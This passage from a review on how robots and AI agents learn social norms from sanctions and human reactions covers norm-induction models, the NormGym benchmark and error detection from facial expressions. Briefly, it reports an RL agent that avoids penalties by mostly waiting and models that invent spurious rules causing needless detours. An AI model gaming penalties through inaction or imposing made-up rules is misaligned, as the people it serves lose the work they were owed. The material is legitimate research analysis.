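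Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, use the first. Their learner assumes that everyone pursues their own goals within a shared set of norms. If a nurse takes the long way round two people who are talking, she has given up time, and a norm would explain why. The update for each candidate norm is

P(norm | act) ∝ P(act | norm) × P(norm)

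where the probability of an act rises exponentially with how good the act would be for someone who obeys that norm. For example, let the direct route be worth 2 points to the nurse and the long route 1. Without a norm she would take the long route about 27% of the time. If a norm took 3 points off the direct route, she would take the long one about 88% of the time. Each detour therefore multiplies the odds of a norm by about 3.3, although nobody has frowned at anyone.

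Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested this in a simulated world where agents collect apples and some have the job of cleaning a river that gets dirty. The learner watched three experienced agents and considered 68 possible norms, five of which were in force. One forbade taking apples from someone else's territory, and another obliged cleaners to clean the river when it was more than 30% dirty. The learner picked up most of the five within 300 steps. Earlier methods that learned by trial and error needed millions of steps, but they did not start with a list of candidate norms or a model of how the world worked.

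By the end, the learner had found 83% of the true norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it had inferred were real, or roughly four real norms and nine false ones. That share fell as the learner observed more. A quarter of the way through, 47% of its inferred norms had been real, though it had found only 25% of the true ones. Some of the mistakes came from coincidence. The learner concluded that agents must not move when the river was more than 55% dirty because it had never seen anyone do so, but the cleaners never let the river get that dirty.

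Other mistakes came from overlapping rules. In the worked example, evidence for one norm counts against the other two, but Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan updated each norm separately to keep the calculation manageable. If cleaners must act when the river is 30% dirty, a rule that they must act at 40% fits the same behaviour, and the learner could end up assigning high probability to both.

Norms that applied to one role were also difficult to learn. Farmers were supposed to pay cleaners in apples, but they had to chase the cleaners to do it and often failed. After 300 steps the learner gave this norm a probability of only about 0.4, because it could not distinguish agents who were failing to meet an obligation from agents who had none. In a separate experiment, new agents replaced older ones. The prohibition on taking too many apples persisted even when agents lived for just 50 steps, but the groups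 lost their obligations even when agents lived for 600.

Reactions could help with these problems. If a farmer fails to pay and the cleaner glares, the obligation probably exists. If someone walks about while the river is filthy and nobody objects, the learner should drop the imaginary prohibition. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan left sanctions out, but they note that a sanction can show that a norm exists and give agents a motive to obey it. Designers can build the motive into a robot, so it mainly needs sanctions as evidence that the norm exists.

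### Learning from public sanctions

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, took the other approach. Their agents see every sanction that anyone gives to anyone else, as if gossip spread instantly. Each agent trains a classifier, a model that looks at a scene and estimates the probability Ψ that the group would disapprove. For each occasion on which one agent could have sanctioned another, the classifier's error is

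−z log Ψ − (1 − z) log(1 − Ψ)

where z is 1 if there was a sanction and 0 if there wasn't. A classifier that gave a sanction a probability of 0.8 has an error of 0.22 if it happens and 1.61 if it doesn't, and training adjusts the classifier to reduce the average error.

This formula counts it as approval whenever someone could punish and doesn't. Vinitsky and colleagues use the example of drivers: if another car is close enough to hear your horn and you don't honk, you have approved of its driving. TAMER, by contrast, learned nothing from a trainer's silence. Counting silence as approval gives the agent far more data, but in the coffee robot's hallway, where people looked at their phones in over a third of interactions, much of that approval would have been inattention. Vinitsky and colleagues also acknowledge that a honk can be a warning instead of a reprimand, but they think drivers can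 usually tell which from the context.

The agents earn a small bonus for sanctioning behaviour their classifier predicts the group would sanction, and a penalty for sanctioning anything else, so they help enforce the norms they are learning. In one game, berries of a given colour grow faster the more of the field they cover, so everyone gains if the group settles on one colour. Half the agents prefer red berries and half prefer green. Groups with the classifier were more likely to settle on one colour and earned more overall, but some settled on blue, which nobody preferred. If a few agents happened to plant blue early and punished others for not planting, the classifiers learned to label planting blue as approved, and the agents then enforced it.

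Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell argue that AI agents should help to enforce norms, because people who deal mostly with agents that never object will have less reason to comply. The blue berries example is a reason for caution, because if a robot misreads a norm and starts to enforce it, other robots may take its sanctions as evidence that the norm is real.

In a second game, agents that learned only from sanctions they saw themselves did better than agents without a classifier but worse than agents that saw every sanction. A care home with several robots might get some of the benefit of seeing every sanction by letting the robots share what they observe.

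The researchers also had to stop training the classifier after a fixed period. When they let it keep learning, the group's earnings rose sharply and then fell, possibly because agents had stopped breaking the norm, so the classifier received no new examples of punishment and stopped recognizing what had been punished. A robot that has stopped interrupting conversations would likewise get no more frowns for it, but if its learning were stopped to keep it from forgetting the norm, it couldn't detect when the norm changed.

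Credit assignment is easy in the games because each agent's colour shows what it last did, so a single image is enough to connect the sanction to the offence. The sanction is a beam that all the agents recognise, but they also fire it at rivals to win berries. A frown is similarly ambiguous, since it can express irritation at a competitor as well as disapproval of someone breaking a norm.

### Why silly rules matter

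A robot that only worked out which acts hurt people and avoided those would miss every norm whose breach harms nobody. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls such norms "silly rules". Obeying a silly rule, such as a dress code, benefits nobody directly, unlike obeying an important rule, such as a speed limit. A silly rule may still mean a great deal to the people who follow it.

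Among the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, men spend at least four hours a day making and repairing arrows. In one season they carried 402 arrows on nine trips and used only nine of them. They smoke every part of the arrow, including the feathers, and use only dark feathers. One man makes much longer arrows with bright feathers, and the others mock him. An AI system that learned to make arrows by keeping only the steps that help them fly would break the same rules as this man. The mockery is the best clue that these practices are norms rather than inefficient habits.

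Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also suggest why groups have silly rules. People want to know whether their neighbours will defend the important rules, but serious breaches are rare. Silly rules give them many low-stakes chances to find out. In simulations, each group had 100 members, who left if they came to believe that too few others would punish a breach. As long as members lost very few points by showing that they would punish, groups with many silly rules kept more of their members when a false rumour made enforcement look weak. These groups also broke up sooner when enforcement really had become too weak, which was the right response. But when members lost 0.02 points per interaction by showing that they would punish, against a stake of 1 point in each important interaction, the groups with the most silly rules soon collapsed.

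Silly rules may also help a group learn to punish. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) put simulated agents in a field with 24 types of berry, one of them poisonous. The poison took effect 100 steps later and cut the value of every berry the agent ate after that. Without a taboo, agents never learned which berry was making them ill. With a taboo, any agent that ate the poisonous berry changed colour at once, and other agents earned points for punishing it. Agents then learned to avoid the berry, because punishment turned a credit assignment problem with a long delay into one with a short delay.

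Adding a second taboo, on a harmless berry, made agents eat even less poison and punish more accurately, probably because they got more practice. It raised the group's total reward only in the middle stages of learning, because punishing agents for eating a harmless berry also reduces reward. The agents did not have to discover the taboos, because the change of colour identified every offender.

Silly rules are also useful for testing robots. A language model's training data includes a great deal about queues and table manners, so good behavior in a familiar setting may only reflect that data. If the norm is arbitrary, the model has to learn it from the community. The disadvantage is that these tests exclude knowledge a real robot could legitimately use, since much of what residents expect is ordinary politeness.

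### NormGym

*NormGym*, the test by Li and colleagues, is built around silly rules. A newcomer joins six to ten agents, counting itself, on a small grid laid out as a café, a library or one of eight other places. It has to reach one target, such as a chair, and then an exit, without breaking a norm that nobody has told it. The formal description is

⟨S, N, A, O, T, R⟩

S, A, T and R have the same meanings as in a Markov decision process. N is the set of possible norms, and O is what the newcomer observes. The newcomer sees the whole state, everyone's actions and every sanction, so only the norm is hidden. For each agent's action, w is 1 if the norm permits it and 0 if not, and the sanction is ω = 1 − w.

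The agent gains 10 points for each target and loses 0.1 for each step and 20 for each breach. A single breach cancels the reward for the whole task, so a shortcut that breaks the norm never raises the total score. The tea-carrying robot's penalty of 3 was too small to ensure this.

The 50 norms fall into four families:

- Twelve access norms restrict where agents may go, for example by forbidding them to leave through the left door.
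- Eleven procedure norms govern how or when they move, as in a ban on moving two turns in a row.
- Sixteen coordination norms set the shape of a queue, such as a zigzag.
- Eleven allocation norms share out doors, seats and space, sometimes by the colour of an agent's shirt.

The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café, where it updates a written belief about the norm while at least one other agent breaks it. The newcomer then uses its final belief in six test episodes, three in the café and three in a place it has not seen. In each episode, the shortest route breaks the norm. The main score is the share of episodes in which the newcomer completes the task without ever breaking the norm.

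| Agent | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All, café | All, new place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 30.3% | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4% | 45.5% | 20.8% | 48.5% | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1% | 0.0% | 37.5% | 15.2% | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 8.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.1% | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0% | 84.8% | 91.7% | 84.8% | 90.7% | 88.7% |
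| Best human result per norm | 100% | 100% | 88% | 67% | 88% | 88% |

The first four score columns are for the café. Three other small models, Qwen3-VL-8B, GLM-4.6V-Flash and Llama-3.2-11B, scored between 0% and 1.3% there. Newer models were available by the end of 2026, so the scores are not an upper limit on what AI can do.

The tasks themselves were easy for the strongest models. Opus 5 averaged 95.7% on reaching its targets in the café, and GPT-5.6 Sol rarely failed once it knew the norm. They failed mostly because they didn't work out the norm. The scores by family are less certain because each is based on only 33 to 48 episodes. Opus 5 led GPT-5.6 Sol by 32 successes to 10 on queues, while GPT-5.6 Sol led by 16 to 10 on allocation.

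For the human score, Li and colleagues report the best result on each norm, because they wanted to show that the norms were learnable, not to measure typical ability. Fifty people each attempted two norms from a random selection of 25, an average of four attempts per norm. If every attempt had the same independent 41% chance of success, at least one of four people would succeed on about 88% of norms. The typical person could therefore have done worse than Opus 5.

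A red X marks every breach and nothing else, so these scores don't measure how hard it is to read people. A robot learning the same norms from frowns would need many more observations, and the models that did poorly with perfect signals would probably do worse.

Li and colleagues also trained conventional reinforcement learning agents from scratch for a million steps on each norm. Without penalties for breaches or collisions, one version reached its targets every time but avoided breaches in only 6.7% of episodes. With the penalties, it reached 10.7% of its targets and spent more than half its steps waiting, and its main score rose only to 8.0%. A robot penalized for every frown may likewise learn to avoid penalties by staying inactive.

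### Other people's mistakes

The language models' beliefs improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then mostly stopped improving, although the models kept breaking the norm. They learned mainly from their own breaches and almost nothing from permitted behaviour. The human participants said they had relied mainly on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must not move within six squares of an agent from another group. It kept this belief for 56 steps, while other agents made 173 such moves without being sanctioned, and revised it only after being sanctioned for one of its own moves. Every breach brings a red X, so a single unpunished move should have been enough to reject the belief. Even with feedback like the frowns in the worked example, where one breach in five draws no frown, each unpunished move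 would have made the belief 4.5 times less likely, and five would have made it nearly 2,000 times less likely.

The models also inferred norms that did not exist, as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner did. Of the separate rules in Opus 5's final beliefs, 43% were spurious and 29% only restated its instructions. For one queueing norm, it described the queue correctly but added a compulsory exit route and several forbidden areas. A care-home robot with such beliefs might offend nobody but still take needless detours. These percentages come from GPT-5.6 Sol, which Li and colleagues used as a judge. It separately rated how accurate the beliefs were, and human raters agreed with about 70% of the ratings they checked.

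An agent can also mistake a shared habit for a norm. Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol on eight norms it had already mastered, but gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still scored 100% on six of the eight. On one of the others, where the bottom door was forbidden, it inferred rules about queueing and right of way from the pauses.

Wynn and colleagues found much more copying. In their experiment, a newcomer joins a group of language models that discuss exam questions, and the others refuse to share their reasoning unless its messages follow a hidden norm, such as including a certain symbol. Individual members also have quirks that nobody enforces. The better a newcomer followed the norm, the more quirks it copied. The researchers then limited the newcomer's answers to 200 words and gave the other members quirks that used up many words,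 such as opening with a sonnet. Children copy fewer pointless actions when copying puts them at a disadvantage, but the models kept copying, and the strongest model's accuracy and norm-following both fell by more than half.

The two results are hard to compare because Li and colleagues chose norms that their model had already mastered, and every breach in *NormGym* brings a visible mark. Wynn and colleagues' newcomer gets only a refusal, which could be a response to any part of its message. There was some evidence that methods that took refusals into account copied less than those that only imitated the group, as one would expect if sanctions help to separate norms from quirks.

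Training has so far helped little. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. One version was trained to pick the right norm from a list, and its accuracy at this rose from 16.6% to 47.0% on the unseen norms. But in the full test, where it had to explore, form a belief and act on it, it succeeded in only 3.9% of café episodes. The best version, trained both to choose permitted actions and to judge other agents' moves, succeeded in 13.7% (7 of 51), up from none before training. It still hardly changed its beliefs after observing what happened to other agents.

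## Responding to reactions in real time

A robot may need dozens of observations to learn a norm, but a resident who holds up a palm wants it to stop now. To respond, the robot only has to recognise the signal quickly and have a suitable action ready, such as stopping, backing away or asking what is wrong.

### Palms, waves and pointing

Directed gestures are the easiest signals to respond to, because people mean the robot to understand them. Recognition usually starts with software that locates the body's joints in each frame of video. OpenPose, for example, finds 25 points on the body, and a program can then calculate how far apart they are and how fast they are moving. A wrist that rises to chest height and stays there suggests a raised palm, while one that moves back and forth suggests a wave. Beckoning and waving someone away can look almost the same at the wrist, so the robot also has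 to detect which way the fingers flick. For pointing, it has to extend a line from the arm and work out what lies along it.

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Signaling Human Intentions to Service Robots*, studied which signals people choose to give a robot when they are busy with someone else. Twenty-four people wore augmented-reality headsets and chatted over coffee with two actors, who played potential employers. A virtual robot waiter moved around the table in the form of a humanoid, a robot dog, a delivery cart or a drone. Each person faced 13 situations twice, once while doing most of the talking and once while mostly listening. A hidden operator controlled the robot, so the study didn't test whether a robot could recognise the signals.

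People used their hands in 85% of the 624 responses and words in 34%. The researchers noted a facial expression in only four responses (0.64%), so a robot that watched only faces would have missed nearly all the instructions. The low figure doesn't mean that people had no reactions, because these responses were attempts to tell the robot something.

To call the robot over, people most often looked at it and beckoned (40% of responses). When it wandered nearby and disturbed the conversation, 48% looked at it and waved it away, while 4% did nothing. When it malfunctioned and rushed towards them, at least 42% said afterwards that they had raised a palm, with or without speaking. Some leaned away.

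Lyu and colleagues also calculated an agreement rate, the chance that two randomly chosen responses to the same situation match exactly. Waving the robot away had the highest rate, at 0.23. Most of that comes from 23 of the 48 responses being identical, since (23/48) × (22/47) is about 0.22. The emergency stop scored only 0.04. But the measure counts a raised palm and a raised palm with the word "stop" as different responses, and a robot that looked only for the palm would recognise both.

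A gesture with several meanings is harder to handle. People also used the dismissive wave to cut the robot off in mid-sentence, to refuse to rate its service and to reject the wrong drink. A robot could often use what it was doing to tell these meanings apart. If it couldn't, stopping its current action would be a reasonable first response to most of them.

The robot's shape affected where people put their hands. They gestured below table height in 31% of responses to the robot dog and above their heads in 13% of responses to the drone. A gesture recogniser that works well on a tall robot may therefore miss many signals on a short one.

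### A robot that pauses and asks

A frown is less clear than a raised palm, so a robot might check what it means before acting on it. Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025), in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, built a system for a robot arm that does this. Two cameras film the person's face, a microphone records speech, and the system works through five steps:

1. Software measures the movements of the facial muscles. A model trained on recordings of people reacting to robot errors judges, moment by moment, whether the face looks like a reaction to an error.

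2. The system flags a possible error if more than half of the last four seconds look like such a reaction. Separately, the language model GPT-4 can raise a flag if something the person said sounds like a response to a mistake.

3. The system checks whether the robot was moving at the time or had moved within the previous three seconds. If not, it ignores the flag.

4. If the flag passes this check, the robot pauses and asks a question such as "Is everything going according to plan?" The questions never mention errors, so as not to make people think that the robot is prone to them.

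5. If the person confirms a problem, the robot apologises and carries out a correction that the researchers programmed in advance. If the person says that all is well, the system becomes less sensitive to facial expressions for a while and then gradually returns to normal.

People can also report an error aloud at any time, without waiting for the question. The system responds to feedback only by temporarily lowering its sensitivity, so the robot could make the same mistake the next day.

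The movement check would need changing for a care home. It makes sense for an arm that makes mistakes when it grasps or drops things, but a robot can also offend people by standing still. If it parked in front of the television and someone scowled ten seconds later, this system would ignore the scowl. The spoken question is awkward too, because a robot that had just interrupted a conversation would interrupt it again to ask whether anything was wrong.

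### What the system caught

Stiber and colleagues tested the system with 28 people. Half worked with the full system and half with a version that responded only to spoken reports. In the first task, people built a bench from pipes that the robot handed them, and the robot once failed to grasp a pipe and once picked up the wrong one. In the second task, they told the robot which box to pack objects into. The robot put a jar of nuts in the box for office supplies and later froze for seven seconds while holding some earbuds.

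| | Assembly | Packing |
|---|---|---|
| Average delay, full system | 8.98 s | 4.78 s |
| Average delay, spoken reports only | 11.22 s | 6.74 s |
| Full system: errors it noticed from reactions | 7.70 s | 5.44 s |
| Full system: errors people reported | 9.77 s | 4.04 s |
| Errors caught, full system | 100% | 100% |
| Errors caught, spoken reports only | 100% | 91.7% |
| Full system: share caught through reactions | 38.5% | 53.8% |

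The full system was about two seconds faster overall in both tasks. In assembly, it detected reactions faster than people reported errors aloud. In packing, the spoken reports were faster on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Stiber and colleagues note that people had nothing to do during packing except watch the robot, whereas in assembly they were often looking at the bench.

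"Reactions" here include both remarks and facial expressions. Facial expressions accounted for 60% of the reactions that led to a detection in assembly and 86% in packing, so the system caught about 23% of all assembly errors and 46% of all packing errors from facial expressions. The packing result is encouraging because the face model was trained on assembly work, not packing.

The times for reactions were measured only up to the first flag, before the robot asked its question. If the question and answer took three seconds, the robot would have confirmed an assembly error after about 10.7 seconds, later than the average spoken report. It had already paused by then, so reading reactions helped it stop sooner but may not have helped it learn sooner what was wrong.

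People also reported errors sooner to the full system than to the simpler one, by about 1.5 seconds in assembly and 2.7 in packing. Stiber and colleagues suggest that a robot that asks questions encourages people to speak up. But its questions would also have pre-empted many of the slowest reports, which would lower the average even if nobody spoke up faster. The assembly result is also weaker than reported, because its t statistic of 1.84 gives a p-value of about 0.07, not 0.038, on the two-tailed test the researchers say they used.

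The 100% detection rate doesn't show that the system reads people well, because participants could report errors it had missed, and a robot that paused and asked after every movement would also catch every error. Stiber and colleagues say that false alarms happened and that participants took the resulting questions well, but they don't say how often the robot asked when nothing was wrong. None of the planned errors was a clear breach of a social norm.

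The questions drew out complaints that people might otherwise have kept to themselves. One participant doubted that the robot could fix an error and had not planned to report it until the robot asked how things were going. But another felt uncomfortable telling the robot it had made a mistake. A care-home resident who is too polite to complain might feel the same discomfort when asked.

### The ERR@HRI competitions

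In the ERR@HRI competitions, teams train models to detect robot errors from people's behaviour. Unlike Stiber and colleagues' study, the competitions have produced false-alarm figures.

The first competition, *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge* (Spitale, Axelsson and colleagues, 2024), used 700 minutes of recordings of 23 employees talking to a robot wellbeing coach at work. Teams had to detect the robot's mistakes (such as interrupting), moments when the person looked awkward, and "interaction ruptures", which covered both. The second, *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (Cao, Parreira and colleagues, 2025), used 16 hours of conversations between 42 people and either a social robot or a voice assistant. One task was to detect when the machine departed from its design, and the other was to detect when the person tried to correct it. The third, *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026), used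 webcam videos of people watching clips of robots and other people. Some clips showed failures, and others stopped before the outcome so that viewers had to predict whether it would be good or bad.

The organisers trained a baseline model for each task and tested it on people whose data it had never seen.

| Task | People in test set | Baseline score |
|---|---|---|
| 2024: robot mistakes | 5 | Macro F1 0.54 |
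| 2024: awkwardness | 5 | Macro F1 0.57 |
| 2024: either | 5 | Macro F1 0.42 |
| 2025: departures from design | 5 | F1 0.24 |
| 2025: attempts to correct the machine | 5 | F1 0.13 |
| 2026: watching a failure | 9 | Macro F1 0.50 |
| 2026: expecting a bad outcome | 6 | AUC 0.56 |

Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding problems and one for recognising their absence. The 2025 scores measure only how well the model found errors, so they cannot be compared with the others. AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen clip of someone expecting a bad outcome than to one of someone expecting a good outcome. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

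Accuracy can make such models look much better than they are, because most of the time nothing is going wrong. *PRISCA at ERR@HRI 2024* (Pramanick and Rossi, 2024) describes an entry that came third of three in the first competition. On the test set, it was 82% accurate for mistakes, 76% for awkwardness and 68% for either. A model that never reported a problem would have scored about 83%, 77% and 66%. On the validation data, the entry found only 2% of the robot's mistakes.

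The winning entry did better, but partly by using information other than people's reactions. *A Time Series Classification Pipeline for Detecting Interaction Ruptures in HRI* reports that this model relied heavily on data about who spoke when, which directly shows when a robot interrupts or fails to answer. Posture data made the model worse. *VITA* (2023), an earlier system for the same kind of coach, also left out body movement because it had not helped. Posture may matter more for a robot that moves around, since people may need to step out of its way.

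False alarms were frequent in the 2025 results. The baseline model detected 39.5% of the machines' departures from their design, or about 34 of 86 judging by its F1 score, and raised 163 false alarms, nearly five for each error it found. Of people's 31 attempts to correct the machine, it found 9 and raised 97 false alarms, almost 11 for each success. If the test sessions were of average length, they lasted about three hours in total, so false alarms about machine errors came nearly once a minute. A care-home robot that paused and asked a question each time would soon be a nuisance. Two teams beat these baselines, but Cao and colleagues don't report the teams' scores.

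In the 2026 competition, the baseline model for detecting failures mostly learned to predict "failure", because 87% of the clips showed one. Its F1 score was 0.89 for clips with a failure and 0.11 for clips without one. Three teams submitted valid models, and each beat the baseline in at least one task, but Parreira and colleagues don't report the winning scores.

### New people and new robots

All three competitions tested models on people who weren't in the training set, and the baselines did little better than chance in most tasks. This suggests the models transferred poorly to strangers. But the organisers didn't also test them on new recordings of people from the training set, so it isn't clear how much of the problem came from the change of person and how much from the difficulty of the task.

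The models in *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (2025) could detect repeated errors across varied interactions with the same person, but the researchers did not test them on people outside the training data. A care-home robot might start with a general model on a resident's first day and adapt it to her over time. Pramanick and Rossi point out that most current methods assume people keep expressing themselves in the same way, but a resident's reactions may change, so the robot would have to keep updating its model.

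There is less evidence about whether models work with new robots. The 2025 data came from a social robot and a voice assistant, but both machines appeared in both the training and test sets, so the scores don't show whether a model trained on one would work with the other. The 2026 competition had an optional task in which teams could train on one set of videos and test on the other. That would test whether a model trained on reactions works on expectations, but not whether it works with a new robot.

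New sensors can bring new problems. In *Why the face?* (2025), 30 people wore a camera that filmed their faces while they watched videos of humans and robots, some showing failures. The researchers had to drop the data from five people, two of whom wore large earrings that shook and spoiled the images.

### What to say after a mistake

Once a robot has noticed a problem, it has to decide how to respond. For *RFM-HRI*, Batra, Pioldi and colleagues (2026) recorded 41 people, 12 of them healthcare workers, fetching items from a robotic crash cart, a hospital trolley for emergency supplies. The cart told people which drawer to open and lit up that drawer. A hidden operator made the cart fail in four ways: it told people to open "the drawer" without saying which, waited three seconds before answering, directed them to the wrong drawer, or said that it did not understand.

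After failures, people most often reported confusion (31%), annoyance (26%) or frustration (20%). Confusion became less common after the first trial, when 45% reported it, while frustration peaked at 28% in the fourth. A robot that learned to recognise only confused faces might therefore miss the reactions of people who had already seen it fail several times. After successes, the most common feeling was surprise, probably because the cart failed in most trials. These are self-reports, so they don't show whether a camera could have detected these feelings. *REPAIR-Bench* (2026) has since turned the recordings into a benchmark for models of robot failure.

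Batra and colleagues also asked what the cart should have done. People most often wanted it to ask them to repeat or clarify the request (74 mentions), to admit the mistake and correct itself (59) or to name the right drawer (45). Spoken repairs made up 64% of all suggestions. That figure may overstate the preference for speech, because the survey for the first 102 of the 214 recordings offered only spoken options. A resident in the middle of a conversation might prefer the robot to back away quietly.

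People reported frustration, confusion or annoyance in 33 of the 40 recordings of the three-second wait failure. A robot that stops to analyse a face could cause the same reactions.

### Adding up the delay

The time from a robot's mistake to its response has four parts:

delay = human reaction + observation + computation + stopping

How long a robot must observe someone before responding depends on how much evidence it requires. Stiber and colleagues' system flags a reaction only when more than half of a four-second window looks like one, so a continuous frown takes at least two seconds to be flagged. Parreira and colleagues limited their windows for detecting failures to two seconds, while the system in *VITA* used ten-second windows. Shorter windows allow faster responses but make false alarms from passing expressions more likely.

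Suppose the care-home robot travels at 0.8 metres per second, needs 0.2 seconds for computation, and takes one second to brake, covering another 0.4 metres as it slows. In one case, a resident raises her palm one second after the robot does something wrong, and the robot needs half a second to recognise the gesture. In another, she starts to frown after 1.5 seconds, about as fast as the people who watched the simulated taxi reacted, and the robot needs to see two seconds of frowning. The delays that Stiber and colleagues measured already include everything up to the flag, so only the braking has to be added.

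| Signal | Time to flag | Time to full stop | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised palm | 1.7 s | 2.7 s | 1.8 m |
| Prompt frown | 3.7 s | 4.7 s | 3.4 m |
| Reaction, as measured in packing | 5.4 s | 6.4 s | 4.8 m |
| Reaction, as measured in assembly | 7.7 s | 8.7 s | 6.6 m |

A resident who is talking to a friend is probably more like the people building a bench than those watching the robot pack. She could also take much longer to react, since people took nearly 19 seconds on average to respond to the coffee robot's errors.

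The robot's short route through the conversation takes six seconds and covers 4.8 metres at this speed. If the gap between the two residents is halfway along, and one of them objects as soon as the robot sets off towards them, a raised palm stops it 0.6 metres short of the gap. A prompt frown stops it a metre beyond the gap, after it has interrupted them. At the measured speeds, it would finish or nearly finish the trip before it could stop.

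Slowing down would help more than a faster computer. At half the speed and with the same brakes, the robot would travel only 1.6 metres before a prompt frown stopped it, well short of the gap. But if it went at half speed as far as the gap, the whole trip would take nine seconds, the same as going round the residents from the start. Whether a slower trip or a pause is worth the extra time depends on how often the robot is wrong about the frown.

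The robot could also gain time by reading people's faces before it does anything wrong. In the 2026 competition, however, the baseline scored 0.56 at predicting what people expected, which was only slightly better than guessing.

Mistakes that last longer are easier to repair. A robot that would otherwise block the television for a minute could move after about nine seconds if its software didn't ignore people's reactions while it was standing still. If it stands too close to someone, it can back away. If it is taking tea to the wrong person in the queue, it can turn to the right one until it hands over the cup. Once the wrong person has started drinking, the robot can only apologise and bring another cup. A beep that wakes a sleeping resident is over before anyone can react, so the robot can avoid that mistake only by knowing beforehand to keep quiet.

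## What errors in reading people cost

A care-home robot spends most of its day doing things that bother nobody. Its software therefore has thousands of chances to detect disapproval wrongly and only a few to detect it correctly.

### False alarms

Take some invented numbers. The robot breaks a norm in 2% of moments. Its software detects a reaction in 90% of those moments and wrongly reports one in 5% of the rest. In 10,000 moments, this gives:

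| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| No breach | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |

Of the 670 alarms, 180 are right (about 27%). Catching every breach would raise that share to 29%, while halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 42%. Engineers would therefore gain more from recordings of residents frowning for other reasons, such as over a crossword, than from more examples of real annoyance.

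A second observer helps more than either. If the robot waits for two people to react, and they judge independently, both react to 81% of breaches (0.9 × 0.9) and to 0.25% of other moments (0.05 × 0.05). When both react, there has been a breach about 87% of the time. But the robot misses 19% of breaches instead of 10%, and it can't use this method when a resident is alone.

People also copy each other's reactions, as customers did at the coffee machine. If the second person copies the first person 10% of the time, the share of double alarms that are correct falls from 87% to 70%. If she does so half the time, it falls to 40%. The robot could count only reactions from people who can't see each other, but residents who share a lounge usually can. Even people who never look at each other may all wince at something unrelated to the robot, such as someone dropping a tray.

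### When to pause and when to change

An alarm that is probably wrong can still be worth acting on. Let p be the probability of a breach, C_false the cost of pausing when nothing is wrong, and C_miss the cost of carrying on with a breach. Pausing costs (1 − p) × C_false on average, and carrying on costs p × C_miss. The robot should pause when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

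If a needless pause loses 1 point and a breach loses 5, the robot should pause when the probability of a breach is above 1/6, or about 17%. A single alarm is enough to justify a pause, because the probability of a breach is then 27%.

The rule assumes that pausing prevents all the harm. Once the robot is halfway through the gap between two residents, stopping might prevent only half the harm. In that case, C_miss is effectively 2.5, the threshold rises to 29%, and the robot should keep going.

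Needless pauses also become more annoying as they add up. If the robot checks for reactions every ten seconds, it will pause about 24 times an hour, 18 of them needlessly. If residents get so tired of this that each needless pause counts as a loss of 2 points, the threshold for pausing again rises to 29% and a single alarm no longer justifies a pause. Asking people to confirm each alarm would reduce the uncertainty but add to the interruptions.

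Under the same rule, the robot needs much stronger evidence to give up the short route for good. In the tea-carrying example, the long route scores 3 points less per trip, so an unnecessary change loses 300 points over 100 trips. If there is a norm, waiting for better evidence might lead to two more breaches, which lose 5 points each. The robot should therefore change routes only if the probability of a norm is above 300/310, or about 97%.

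One alarm leaves the robot far from certain that taking the short route breaks a norm. If it starts with a 2% probability that it does, one alarm raises this to 27%, a second to 87% and a third to 99%, provided the alarms are independent. Three frowns from the same resident are not independent, since she may just dislike the robot.

A mistaken change is also hard to correct. Once the robot stops taking the short route, it can't find out that nobody minds. It could try the route again occasionally, but if the norm is real, each test offends someone.

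### Late, rare and wrong feedback

Arakawa and colleagues tested how well agents learn when feedback is imperfect, using programs in place of human observers. In one test, an agent had to find a goal five squares away in an eight-by-eight maze. It earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.01 for each step. The simulated observer gave positive feedback for moves that brought the agent closer to the goal and negative feedback for the rest.

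The researchers compared four methods. One used only the task reward, and another added the observer's feedback to that reward. A third, Deep TAMER, learned only from feedback. DQN-TAMER learned to predict the task reward (Q) and the feedback (H) separately, then chose the action with the highest value of

α_q × Q + α_h × H

where the two α's set how much each prediction counts.

Feedback arrived immediately 30% of the time, one step late 60% of the time and two steps late 10% of the time. Adding the feedback to the task reward helped when there was no delay, but with these delays it did no better than ignoring the feedback. DQN-TAMER still benefited from late feedback, even though it used a delay model that wrongly gave all three delays equal probability.

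When feedback was rare, every method learned more slowly, and Deep TAMER did particularly badly. It also stopped improving when the observer left after 30 rounds, while DQN-TAMER kept learning from the task reward. In a second game, where a taxi had to collect and deliver a passenger, DQN-TAMER again did best after the observer left.

The evidence on wrong feedback is weaker. It comes only from the small robot in the physical maze, and the researchers reported no comparison with error-free feedback, so it isn't clear how much the misread expressions slowed the robot down.

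DQN-TAMER's main safeguard, shrinking the feedback weight α_h towards zero, could backfire with social norms. It was safe in the maze, where the researchers multiplied α_h by 0.9999 at every step, because the observer and the task reward favoured the same goal. In the care home, the task reward favours the shortcut and only people's reactions count against it. Suppose the short route has a Q of 4 and an H of −5, and the long route has a Q of 1 and an H of 0. The robot then takes the long route only while α_h is above 0.6. If α_h starts at 1, it falls below 0.6 after about 5,100 steps, and the robot goes back to interrupting conversations. Designers would have to keep α_h high, which would leave the robot permanently exposed to errors in the feedback.

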